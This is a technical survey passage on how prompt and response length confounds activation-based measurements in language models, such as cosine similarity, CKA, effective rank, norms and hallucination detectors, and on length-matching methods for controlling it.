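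These correlations show that length affects the measure. Python solutions have the fewest tokens, which under the paper's formula should lower Python's cosines with other languages. The paper instead argues that the low token counts inflate those cosines and make Python look central. The positive correlation fits the formula's prediction, since Python proximity was lower when the lengths were more unequal. Length may therefore have reduced Python's measured similarity to other languages.

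They recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. It compares two matrices $X$ and $Y$ whose rows correspond to matched tokens, after subtracting each column's average:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

In CodeLlama-7B, switching from cosine to CKA reduced the variance explained by length and two other predictors from 72% to 13% and changed length's standardised coefficient from +0.86 to −0.37. In Mistral-7B, length explained less than 1% of the variance in CKA.

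CKA also depends on the number of rows. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random states with $d$ independent entries each, it is about $d/(n+d)$. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports a matching CKA of 0.093 for 10,000 random states of 1,024 entries. With 20 matched tokens and 4,096 entries, unrelated random states would score 0.995. Real states concentrate in fewer directions, which lowers the score, but Mitra and Kumar required only three shared tokens per sentence pair, and having so few tokens raises it. Their average CKA of 0.9997 in Mistral-7B is therefore weak evidence that the model represents two languages alike, and a score so close to the maximum has little room to vary with length.

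Their check with random vectors does not settle the matter either. One sequence in each pair had 100 tokens and the other had at least 100, so they could compute CKA on 100 matched rows for every pair.

The first-token spike can have the opposite effect on cosines and make short prompts look more alike. Suppose two prompts have the same first-token spike, with a norm of 593. Their later states have norms of 42, with a cosine of 0.5 between states in the same prompt and zero between states in different prompts. The cosine between the two averaged vectors is then 0.51 if each prompt has 20 tokens and 0.01 if each has 200. Cosines can therefore rise or fall with length, depending on which shared component is stronger, the spike or the common direction of the later tokens.

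A cosine computed from the last token can still depend on length. Mitra and Kumar paired 400 captions of different lengths with one image of random noise in CLIP, a model that matches text to images. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in similarity when they used the standard end-of-text token, and less than 1% when they averaged the tokens.

### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many directions a prompt's states spread across. Put the $n$ states into a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns, and let $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$. Then

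$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

The effective rank of a prompt's activations cannot exceed the smaller of the number of tokens, $n$, and the number of dimensions, $d$. A 20-token prompt therefore has an effective rank of at most 20, while a 200-token prompt can reach 200 if the model has at least 200 dimensions. When a text has more tokens than the model has dimensions, the number of dimensions sets the limit. In *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches*, Krishnan and Schulz (2026) studied stored keys and values with 1,024 tokens and 128 dimensions per head, so the rank could not exceed 128.

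Length also matters below the limit. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that a related measure, the participation ratio $(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2/\sum_k\lambda_k^2$, is strongly biased in small samples. For example, if states vary equally in 50 independent directions, the participation ratio is about 14 with 20 tokens and 40 with 200. Chun and colleagues propose a corrected estimator and report that it does not depend on sample size, including on activations from a large language model.

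The first-token spike makes short prompts look even simpler by lowering their effective rank. In the norm example, the first token accounts for 91% of the total squared norm in a 20-token prompt and 50% in a 200-token one. Even if all the states were perpendicular, the effective ranks would be only 1.7 and 28. Without the first token, they would be 19 and 199.

*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports that in Pythia-410M, prompt entropy, which measures the same kind of spread, grows with prompt length because there are more tokens. *Layer by Layer* (2025) adds that in the same model it grows more slowly after normalisation, and suggests that each further token contributes less new information. But sampling alone can also produce diminishing growth. In the 50-direction example, ten times as many tokens raise the participation ratio less than threefold, even though the tokens are independent.

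*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) controls for average sequence length when relating effective rank to model size, and the direction of the relationship does not change. This control is useful, but length is more likely to confound comparisons between tasks, where the prompts differ, than comparisons between model sizes, which can use the same prompts.

### A study in which pooling changed the result

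*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* shows how much the choice of summary can matter in practice. The study averaged the states over the tokens of each passage, separately at every layer, for 10,000 web passages of up to 512 tokens. It then used CKA to measure how similar the layers of a model were to each other, and combined these similarities into one number, the effective depth:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(1-k/L)\,r(k)}.$$

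Here $L$ is the number of layers and $r(k)$ is the average CKA between layers $k$ apart. The effective depth is 1 if every pair of layers has a CKA of 1, and $L$ if every pair has a CKA of 0. The study compares it with $2L/(L+1)$, its value in an idealised model whose layers all add equally large, unrelated updates. A positive gap means the real model's layers are more similar to each other than the idealised model's layers are.

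With ordinary averaging, 15 of 16 models had positive gaps, between 21% and 44%, while Gemma-3-12B had a gap of −17%. The researchers then repeated the analysis in four ways that limit the influence of the first token and large norms. The table shows the gaps for four of the 16 models and for Gemma-3-27B, which they tested separately.

| Model | Ordinary average | Position 1 only | Each token scaled to norm 1 | Largest component removed | Largest three removed |
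|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | −17% | +42% | +34% | +31% | +27% |
| Gemma-3-27B | −8% | +26% | +7% | +3% | +28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +24% | +41% | +41% | +39% | +35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +41% | +16% | +44% | +39% | +36% |
| Pythia-70M | +28% | −7% | +30% | +20% | +11% |

All four changes made Gemma-3-12B's gap positive. The general conclusion also held for the other models, except in the six-layer Pythia-70M when the researchers used only position 1. But the sizes of the gaps were less stable than their signs. Llama-3.1-8B's gap was very different in size from Qwen3.5-9B's under ordinary averaging but similar after scaling the tokens.

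The control that uses only position 1 ignores almost all of the passage, because the model has processed just two tokens by then. Scaling every token to the same norm is a better test of the spike because it uses the whole text. The most direct check would be to leave out the first token and average the rest, but none of the four controls does this.

Passage length may explain part of the effect, though the study did not test this. If the first token has the same state $v$ in every passage, it adds $v/n$ to the average over a passage's $n$ tokens. CKA subtracts the average over passages, so this term would cancel if all passages had the same length. If lengths differ, some variation remains along the direction of $v$, and it depends only on passage length. For example, a spike of 593 contributes 5.9 in a 100-token passage and 1.2 in a 512-token one. Only layers with a spike would contain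 this variation, which could make them look less similar to layers without one. Repeating the analysis on passages of equal length would test this.

### Why counting tokens as samples exaggerates significance

A study with 100 prompts per category may have thousands of tokens. If the researcher treats each token as an independent sample, even a tiny length effect can look highly significant. Tokens from the same prompt share a topic, a style and much of their context, so their measurements tend to be correlated.

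Suppose that one category has 100 prompts of 20 tokens and the other has 100 prompts of 200, and that we leave out each prompt's first token. Norms have a standard deviation of 3, and drift creates a difference of 0.42 between the categories, or 1% of the usual norm. If we treat the remaining 1,900 and 19,900 tokens as independent, the standard error is 0.072. The difference is then 5.8 standard errors, with a p-value below one in 100 million.

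Now suppose that any two tokens in a prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of a prompt's average over $k$ tokens is

$$\sigma^2\left[0.3 + \frac{0.7}{k}\right].$$

The 19 tokens in a short prompt then provide as much information about the category average as 3.0 independent tokens, and the 199 in a long prompt only as much as 3.3. The correct standard error is 0.24, so the same difference is 1.75 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.08.

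The same mistake can occur with other units. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) warns that attention heads in a layer share inputs, so testing them as independent inflates statistical significance. Krishnan and Schulz make a similar point about layers that process the same text. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the units are a model's repeated responses to the same prompts, and treating them as independent would have inflated the effective sample size of one measurement more than a hundredfold.

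A cluster bootstrap avoids this problem by resampling whole prompts. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all their tokens, recomputes the difference between the categories, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results give a 95% confidence interval. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) uses this method with 10,000 repetitions for questions about shared documents. Resampling individual questions would have overstated the effective sample size by a factor of about three, making the standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.7.

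Correct standard errors do not remove the length effect. With 1,000 prompts per category instead of 100, the difference of 0.42 would be 5.5 standard errors even when counting each prompt as one observation. The effective-depth study resampled whole passages and found very narrow confidence intervals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for effective depth divided by the number of layers was 0.0459 to 0.0462. Yet scaling the tokens before averaging changed the same model's gap from 24% to 41%, far more than the sampling error.

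## Reported task differences and how much of them is length

After a correction for length, some published task differences remain, some nearly disappear, and at least one changes sign. Others have not been corrected, so the share that comes from length is unknown. The length involved is sometimes that of the prompt and sometimes that of the model's response.

### How much task categories differ in length

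*The Perplexity Paradox* (Johnson, 2026) gives average prompt lengths of 89 tokens for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and 156 tokens for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In the earlier example with a first-token norm of 593 and later norms of 42, this difference in length alone makes the average norm 6% higher for code than for arithmetic. With a sink gap of $g = 6$, the last token's sink share is 0.82 for code and 0.72 for arithmetic.

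The same paper elsewhere lists HumanEval's average as about 200 tokens. With that figure, the average norm for code would be 2% lower than for arithmetic instead of 6% higher. Token counts depend on the model's vocabulary and on what the researcher includes in the prompt, so published averages can't replace a count of the tokens the model under study processes.

Few-shot prompts put solved examples before the question, which makes them much longer than bare instructions. Adding five 156-token examples to an average GSM8K prompt lengthens it to 936 tokens, and the last token's sink share falls from 0.72 to 0.30.

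Adding examples to a prompt changes more than its length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) evaluates methods for detecting false answers, with and without five examples in the prompt. One method, Eigenscore, measures how much the model's internal states differ between several sampled answers to the same question. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer above a random correct one) rose from 0.686 without examples to 0.747 with them. The examples also show the model what format the answer should have, so this rise is not evidence that longer prompts improve detection.

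### Code and reasoning prompts of similar length

Johnson compared code prompts with prompts for step-by-step reasoning, with and without control for prompt length, by deleting some of the tokens in each prompt and measuring the quality of the model's answers. Code prompts tolerated heavy deletion much better. With 30% of the tokens kept, answer quality was 2.14 standard deviations higher for code than for reasoning, but with 70% kept it was 0.52 standard deviations lower.

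The code prompts were shorter, and short prompts may respond differently to deletion. Johnson first added prompt length to a regression, and the difference between the categories remained. This is weak evidence that the difference isn't due to length, because the regression used the same length slope at every level of deletion. If short prompts lose less from heavy deletion than long ones do, each level needs its own slope.

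A second analysis avoids this problem by using only prompts of similar length (67 to 134 tokens), with 298 trials per category. The categories still responded differently to deletion, and the reported share of variance explained by this difference rose from 8.1% to 10.2%. The F statistics in the same tables imply larger shares, about 13% and 17%, so the exact size is uncertain. The share rises in both calculations, which suggests that length did not create the difference.

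The finding may still not apply to code in general. In the length-controlled analysis, code quality stayed above 99% when at least 60% of the tokens remained. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the pass rate fell from 54.6% with the full prompt to 32.3% with 60% of the tokens. The decline was steady, with no plateau above 60%, although Johnson treats the MBPP results as confirmation of the threshold.

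Johnson measures answer quality, so the study does not test whether activations or attention differ between code and reasoning. None of the other studies below compares activations or attention across prompt categories both with and without controlling for length.

### Internal paths on easy and hard problems

The most thorough length correction concerns generated text. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) asked whether models process hard problems differently from easy ones or simply for longer. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together). They compared six reasoning models with five ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same family and size, with two of the reasoning models sharing a baseline.

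They put the problems in each domain on a common difficulty scale by fitting a standard test-scoring model to the success rates of 32 language models. The scoring model sets the probability that language model $j$ solves problem $i$ to $\sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$, where $\theta_j$ is the language model's ability, $b_i$ is the problem's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The fitted difficulties had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.56 with existing labels such as contest ratings.

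They then recorded the state at every tenth generated token in five layers. In each layer, these states $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T$ form a path. Its directness is the distance between its ends divided by the distance travelled:

$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}.$$

A straight path has a directness of 1, and a path that returns to its starting point has a directness of 0.

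Longer paths are usually less direct even if nothing else about them changes. If a path has $T$ steps, each of length $a$ and in a random direction, the distance travelled is $Ta$. The steps partly cancel, so the ends are about $\sqrt{T}\,a$ apart and directness is about $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the states instead vary independently around a fixed average, the first and last states are typically as far apart as any two neighbours, so directness is about $1/T$.

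| Response length | Steps $T$ | Directness, random steps | Directness, independent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Harder problems led to longer responses, so length alone would produce a negative correlation between difficulty and directness. On programming problems, the median rank correlation across the six reasoning models was −0.73. Gjølbye and colleagues then fitted directness to the logarithm of response length and correlated difficulty with the residuals. The median became +0.41, and the correlation was positive for all six models. For a given response length, these models therefore took more direct paths on harder programming problems. The baselines had a median of −0.04.

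The other domains gave weaker results. The table shows the median corrected correlations, including separate results for correct and incorrect responses.

| Domain | Models | All responses | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Reasoning | +0.41 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Programming | Baseline | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | Reasoning | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Mathematics | Baseline | −0.11 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
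| Satisfiability | Reasoning | +0.26 | +0.51 | +0.31 |
| Satisfiability | Baseline | +0.24 | +0.23 | +0.16 |

Gjølbye and colleagues say the correlation reversed sign in all three domains, but in mathematics it nearly vanished. In satisfiability it became positive, but by almost the same amount in both groups of models, so the overall result gives little reason to attribute the change to reasoning training. The groups differ clearly only in programming, and even there the correlation is much weaker among incorrect responses.

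Length also affected the number of dimensions the paths occupied. The researchers counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance in a path's states. On programming problems, the median correlation between this count and difficulty fell from +0.65 to +0.18 in the reasoning models after correction for length, and from +0.24 to −0.03 in the baselines. On satisfiability problems, it fell from +0.58 to 0.00 in the reasoning models. Most or all of the apparent link between harder problems and a richer set of internal states therefore came from longer responses.

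### How far to trust the corrected result

Gjølbye and colleagues tried four forms of length correction, and the size of the corrected correlation for directness depends on which one is used. Fitting directness to $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the response length, ranked the results almost exactly as the main correction did, with an agreement of 0.96. The agreement was −0.003 when they fitted the logarithm of directness to the logarithm of length, and −0.62 when they compared responses within bands of similar length.

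These disagreements matter because directness is a power of length in both simple cases above, and a power relationship is a straight line when both quantities are plotted as logarithms. The double-logarithm form is therefore at least as natural as the one used for the main results. The gap between reasoning models and baselines on programming problems remained under all four corrections, although its size varied, so it is reasonable to trust the gap more than the value of +0.41 or the ranking of individual models.

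A second measure, the variability of the path's curvature, gave more consistent rankings across the corrections, but its effect size still varied. On programming problems, its median correlation with difficulty in the reasoning models ranged from −0.50 to −0.02.

The two groups also produced different kinds of text. For most reasoning models, the researchers analysed the marked block of reasoning before the answer. Baselines have no such block, so the researchers used everything before the first code block, which in one 32-billion-parameter baseline was typically the first 38% of the output. Using the full output instead changed the baselines' correlations by 0.09 on average and by 0.22 at most. These changes are large compared with the baselines' median correlation of −0.04, but too small to explain the 0.45 gap between the groups.

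The corrected correlation was already present in the first tenth of the programming responses, which suggests that it does not depend on how the responses end. However, the first tenth of a long response contains more tokens than the first tenth of a short one, so this test does not compare the same token positions.

The cause of the corrected relationship is still unclear. A linear classifier could partly predict a problem's difficulty from the states, so the researchers removed the directions it used in one 7-billion-parameter model. The corrected correlation stayed at 0.48. In four of the six reasoning models, the relationship was closely associated with how often the model changed strategy or expressed doubt. Since a token's state depends on the text, the paths may differ just because models write differently on hard problems.

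The study shows that correcting for length can reverse a conclusion as well as weaken it. However, the lengths are all response lengths, and every comparison is between easy and hard problems within one domain, so the study does not show that code and mathematics prompts produce different states at equal prompt length.

### Activation norms as a sign of reasoning

In the slides for their ICML 2026 spotlight paper on activation norms, Zhang and colleagues state that the norm reveals both a task's domain and its difficulty. Their evidence comes from several statistics that depend on length to different degrees, and they did not match response lengths between benchmarks for any of them.

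The total norm depends most directly on length because it is a sum over tokens. At layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, the total was about eight times larger on AIME than on BBH, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks. Responses could have up to 16,384 tokens. If AIME responses averaged that maximum and BBH responses averaged about 2,090 tokens, the norm per token would be the same on both, and length would account for the whole gap in totals. Dividing each total by its number of tokens would show how much of the gap remains.

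A second statistic divides the norm at the last layer by the norm at the first layer compared. The token count cancels because both layers process the same tokens. The ratio was highest on AIME and GPQA and lowest on the two sets of school arithmetic problems. This is better evidence of a link with difficulty, but AIME and GPQA also have long responses. If norms change more with position in later layers than in earlier ones, the ratio will still depend on length.

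The statistics on norm peaks offer the best evidence of a difference between domains. Zhang and colleagues counted a token as a peak if its norm was unusually high compared with other tokens in the same response. Mathematics responses had fewer but larger peaks than responses to knowledge questions. Length alone does not easily explain this difference. AIME responses are long and school arithmetic responses are short, yet both showed the mathematics pattern. GPQA responses are also long but resembled those to other knowledge questions.

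The threshold for a peak is estimated from the response so far, so it is less reliable in short responses and near the start of long ones. The peak comparison also used only a few benchmarks in each domain. Comparing the first few hundred generated tokens on every benchmark, with prompts of similar length, would be a stronger test.

Position is a smaller problem in their comparison of responses with and without explicit reasoning, which uses the same questions and compares norms at the same generation step, after about the same number of tokens. Norms were higher with reasoning, and the gap grew later in the response. This supports a real difference between the two modes, but not necessarily one in reasoning intensity, because the text also differs.

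The paper's theorem links the strength of reasoning-related features to another statistic, the norm of a response's average state, which is different from the average or the sum of the token norms. Averaging cancels variation between tokens, so this norm tends to be smaller for longer responses, which works against the increase the theorem predicts. A higher total norm on hard benchmarks is therefore not evidence for the theorem.

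### Suppressing high-norm tokens

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether high-norm tokens matter for the model's answers. They multiplied the states of these tokens by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers. As a control, they did the same to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, with 1% of tokens suppressed per layer.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B, unchanged | High-norm | Random | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, unchanged | High-norm | Random |
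|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 66.3 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 18.3 | 23.3 |
| GSM8K | 96.1 | 86.1 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| GPQA | 58.8 | 11.4 | 46.8 | 50.5 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| BBH | 85.3 | 52.8 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |

Suppressing high-norm tokens lowered accuracy more than random suppression did on all four benchmarks in both models. The difference was very large in Qwen3-14B on GPQA, but only about one point in the Llama model. In a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on BBH fell to 58.6% with high-norm suppression and to 76.4% with random suppression.

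Within one benchmark, the difference between suppressing high-norm tokens and suppressing random tokens does not depend on response length, because both conditions suppress the same share of tokens. The experiment therefore shows that high-norm tokens matter more to the answer than randomly selected ones, at least in most of these models.

The comparison with random tokens does not show that the importance of high-norm tokens comes from reasoning. The random tokens matched the high-norm tokens in number but not in position or type. High-norm tokens in late layers were often words such as "if", "but" and "so", which structure an argument, and they may also be concentrated in particular parts of a response. Choosing control tokens of the same type from similar positions would separate the effect of a high norm from the effects of type and position.

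The suppression method also makes the result harder to interpret. Multiplying a state by 0.1 keeps its direction, so after rescaling, the next layer receives almost the same input as before. The main effect comes later, because each new update is ten times larger relative to the reduced state. The experiment therefore gives later computation more weight relative to earlier computation, rather than simply removing the token's information.

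Response length may explain part of the difference in how much suppression lowers accuracy on different benchmarks. In Qwen3-1.7B, randomly suppressing 0.5% of tokens reduced accuracy on AIME from 35.4% to 6.7%, but on GSM8K only from 90.0% to 88.3%. If AIME responses are ten times as long, they contain ten times as many suppressed tokens, and any one of them could cause an error. The larger drop on AIME therefore does not by itself show that hard problems are more sensitive to each suppressed token.

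The researchers also used norms to choose between several responses to the same question. One version selects the response with the largest total norm, which favours long responses. On AIME 2024 it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 60.0% to 66.7%. A version that counts peaks and divides by the number of tokens gave the same accuracy, so the gain probably does not come only from choosing longer responses. Selecting the longest response each time and comparing the results would test this directly.

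### Response length as a hallucination detector

*The Illusion of Progress* makes this kind of check for hallucination detectors, which are meant to identify false answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions from three datasets, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct. Wrong answers tended to be longer. The table compares three detectors with answer length alone, showing AUROC averaged over the datasets for prompts with five examples.

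| Detector | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length of one answer | – | – | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | – | – | 0.721 | 0.713 |

Effective rank, which grows with the number of tokens, performed almost exactly as well as the length of a single answer. Eigenscore performed slightly better than average answer length in Llama and slightly worse in Mistral. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, performed better than length in both models and correlated less strongly with length.

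These results do not prove that the detectors measure only length. A correlation of 0.89 leaves about 20% of Eigenscore's variance unexplained by a linear relationship with length, and that remainder could still help identify false answers. The study did not re-evaluate the detectors after removing the effect of length from their scores, or test whether a detector improves predictions that already use length.

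Length can also be a useful signal. If a model writes more when it is wrong, a detector that relies on length will work as long as that pattern holds. But its success would not be evidence of an internal sign of falsehood. The detector could fail on tasks where correct answers are long, or after a prompt change that makes all answers short.

The grading method can add another length effect. Many earlier evaluations used ROUGE, which scores an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer in the same order. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the usual threshold for correctness, whether or not they were true. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding content, AUROC under this grading rose from 0.852 to as much as 0.964 on one dataset. A detector that responds to length can therefore look better because the grading also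 penalises length.

### Attention entropy as a sign of failure

More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used attention entropy to predict wrong answers to mathematics problems. They measured entropy at each generated token in two small Qwen2.5 models, then gave a classifier the average and maximum over the response and measures of how entropy varied between layers. They compared this classifier with one that used the uncertainty of the model's output.

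| Problems | Model size | AUROC, output uncertainty | AUROC, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| MATH-500 | 1.5 billion | 0.626 | 0.675 |
| MATH-500 | 3 billion | 0.582 | 0.658 |

The attention measures gave better predictions in all three cases, though the gain on GSM8K was small. The p-values probably overstate the certainty of these gains because they come from repeated splits of the same problems, which are not independent samples.

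More and Pawar did not normalise entropy or control for response length. Average and maximum entropy both tend to rise with response length, which could help the classifier if the model writes more on problems it gets wrong.

The classifier's weights also fit a length effect. On MATH-500 with the larger model, a high maximum entropy predicted failure, while a high average predicted success. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and attention is spread evenly over the visible tokens, so entropy is the logarithm of their number. The maximum then exceeds the average by about 0.45 nats in a 200-token response and by 0.73 nats in an 800-token response. A classifier that adds the maximum and subtracts the average could therefore detect long responses even if there were no sudden loss of focus.

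More and Pawar may be right to interpret the high maximum as a breakdown in the model's focus. Real heads do not attend evenly, and a spike in entropy at one step could carry information that length does not. Adding the number of generated tokens to both classifiers would show whether attention still improves the prediction.

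## Matching prompts by length

The simplest way to control for length is to compare prompts with the same number of tokens. Researchers can select prompts that already match, or shorten or lengthen the ones that don't. Selection changes which prompts represent each category. Editing lets researchers keep all the prompts, but it alters the model's input, and the effect depends on where in the prompt the edit falls.

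### Sampling within length bins

Bin matching takes four steps:

1. Count the tokens in every prompt and find the range of lengths that both categories cover.
2. Divide this range into narrow bins.
3. In each bin, draw the same number of prompts at random from each category. The smaller group sets the number.
4. Discard everything else, including bins that contain only one category.

This gives the two categories nearly the same distribution of lengths. Johnson built the length-matched sample of code and reasoning prompts this way, with bins five tokens wide, and kept 596 of about 2,030 trials. The shares of code and reasoning prompts below any given length differed by at most 8.9 percentage points (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.089).

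Code and reasoning prompts still differed in the length-matched sample and in the analysis of covariance, which used all the trials and adjusted for length. The effect sizes from the two analyses are not strictly comparable, because the degrees of freedom imply six levels of deletion in the full analysis and five in the matched one.

Matching can also leave an unrepresentative sample. GSM8K prompts average 156 tokens, but Johnson's upper limit is 134. Every GSM8K prompt in the matched sample is therefore shorter than average, so the result may not hold for longer problems.

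A cruder way to match prompts is to keep only those within one wide range of lengths. In *Imag-Eval*, Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026) tested whether image generators follow instructions of increasing difficulty. Harder prompts were generally longer, so they repeated the analysis using only prompts of 50 to 77 tokens, about 100 per difficulty level. The average lengths were 65 tokens for easy prompts, 63 for medium and 67 for hard. Scores for most skills still fell as difficulty increased, and the two-token difference between easy and hard prompts is unlikely to explain that. Like Johnson, they measured output quality, not activations.

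Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, applied bin matching to activations. The study tested whether one direction in the states of Qwen3-0.6B separates reasoning problems from factual questions. Nabi first compared competition mathematics with short factual questions, and token count alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi then added two more datasets and matched the groups in bins ten tokens wide, which left 400 of 97,477 prompts and reduced the AUROC of token count to 0.66.

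If length no longer carried any information, the AUROC would be 0.5. Some information can remain because the longer category tends to fill the upper end of each bin. Suppose that each bin $b$ holds the same share $p_b$ of both categories, and that length has an AUROC of $A_b$ within it. Two prompts from different bins are equally likely to be in either order, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \sum_b p_b^2\left(A_b - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

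Since $A_b$ cannot exceed 1, an AUROC of 0.66 requires $\sum_b p_b^2$ to be at least about 0.33. Taken at face value, this means that either most prompts fell into about three bins or fewer, or the bins were not exactly balanced. Narrower bins would help in the first case.

After matching, a single direction in the states separated the groups perfectly, but a classifier that used only word frequencies also reached an AUROC of 0.99. Matching had removed most of the length difference but not the difference in vocabulary, so the result does not show that the model represents reasoning itself.

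### Pairing prompts one to one

In a paired design, researchers match each prompt with one of nearly the same length from the other category and analyze the difference within each pair. They can also match the pair on a second feature. In models without a start token, the first token is a good choice because it can affect the output of some heads at every later position.

Strictly pairing prompts by length can discard almost all of them. When Nabi paired competition problems with factual questions of nearly equal length, only 20 examples remained, too few to train and test a classifier on states with 1,024 entries. Pairing is more practical when one category has a very large pool of prompts that covers the other's whole length range.

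### Cutting prompts to a common length

Cutting tokens from the end of a prompt leaves the remaining tokens' states unchanged, but it can remove the task. If we cut a 400-token conversation to match a 20-token code prompt, we may keep only the chat template and the start of a system message.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports a related error, found while auditing earlier versions of the paper. A classifier had to use the model's averaged states to pick which of two final replies to the same conversation a person had preferred. After the software cut each conversation to its first 384 tokens, the two inputs were identical in 649 of 8,000 test pairs. In 615 of these, the cut had removed the only part that differed, and in the other 34 the texts were identical to begin with.

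Keeping only the first 384 tokens left 649 pairs with identical inputs. These produced identical states, and the scoring rule counted the ties as errors. Measured accuracy was 56.5% overall and 61.5% on the 7,351 pairs that still differed. Counting ties as half correct raised overall accuracy to 60.6%, which matched the accuracy from keeping the last 384 tokens. Kirin recommends keeping the end of the text when the difference is there, and always counting how many pairs have identical inputs.

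Cutting from the front keeps the end of the text but changes every remaining state, because each token now has fewer tokens to attend to and the prompt has a new first token. If the cut also removes the start token, the attention sink may move or disappear.

Removing the middle of a prompt can ruin the task too. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shortened prompts from BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple facts in the text of books. When the middle 75% was removed, the facts survived in fewer than 1% of prompts, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.92 to 0.31. When all the facts were kept and only other text was removed, its score was 0.95. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 0.20 to 0.06 under the first method and rose to 0.28 under the second. The drops under the first method came mostly from losing the information needed to answer, not from the shorter context.

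Prompts cannot always be made the same length without changing the task. A quarter of the BABILong prompts contained no book text, so the second method had nothing to remove from them.

### Adding filler before or after the task

Filler extends the shorter prompts with text irrelevant to the task. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, filler at the end leaves every task token's state unchanged, while filler at the front can change them all.

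The table shows how the sink share changes when we extend a 20-token prompt to 200 tokens with filler. It uses the earlier example of a sink with a constant gap of $g = 6$ and assumes that filler tokens behave like any others. The averages exclude the start token, which stays at position 0.

| Prompt | Average over task tokens | Average over all tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, no filler | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
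| 20 tokens, then 180 of filler | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 180 tokens of filler before the task | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 200 tokens, no filler | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Adding filler to the short prompt does not equalise the average over task tokens, whether the filler goes at the end or the front. Filler at the end leaves the average unchanged, while filler at the front overcorrects because it moves all the short prompt's task tokens late in the sequence, whereas the long prompt's are spread over all positions.

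The average over all tokens does match, but 90% of the extended prompt is filler. Suppose code tokens have norms 10% higher than other tokens. After we add 180 filler tokens with ordinary norms, the average for the code prompt is only about 1% higher, so the filler hides most of the difference.

For studies that read the last token, filler usually works better at the front, because it matches the token's position and keeps the task text directly before that token. With filler at the end, the last token follows 180 tokens of irrelevant text, and the model may use those tokens to continue computing on the task. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler between a question and its answer raised accuracy on several tasks, while filler before the question did not.

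### Choosing the filler

Repeating a single token is a convenient way to lengthen a prompt, but the repeated token can behave unlike ordinary text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an early layer of Llama-2, the token's norm grows with the number of repetitions until it resembles the start token's. Such filler could add many large norms to an average that should contain only one, the start token's.

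A text made of one repeated token also has no first-token sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that inserting a single different token raised the sink score from zero to between 0.68 and 0.80 in Llama-2-7B but left it near zero in Pythia-1B. In a model without a start token, different text later in the prompt cannot create a sink for queries inside an opening run of identical tokens.

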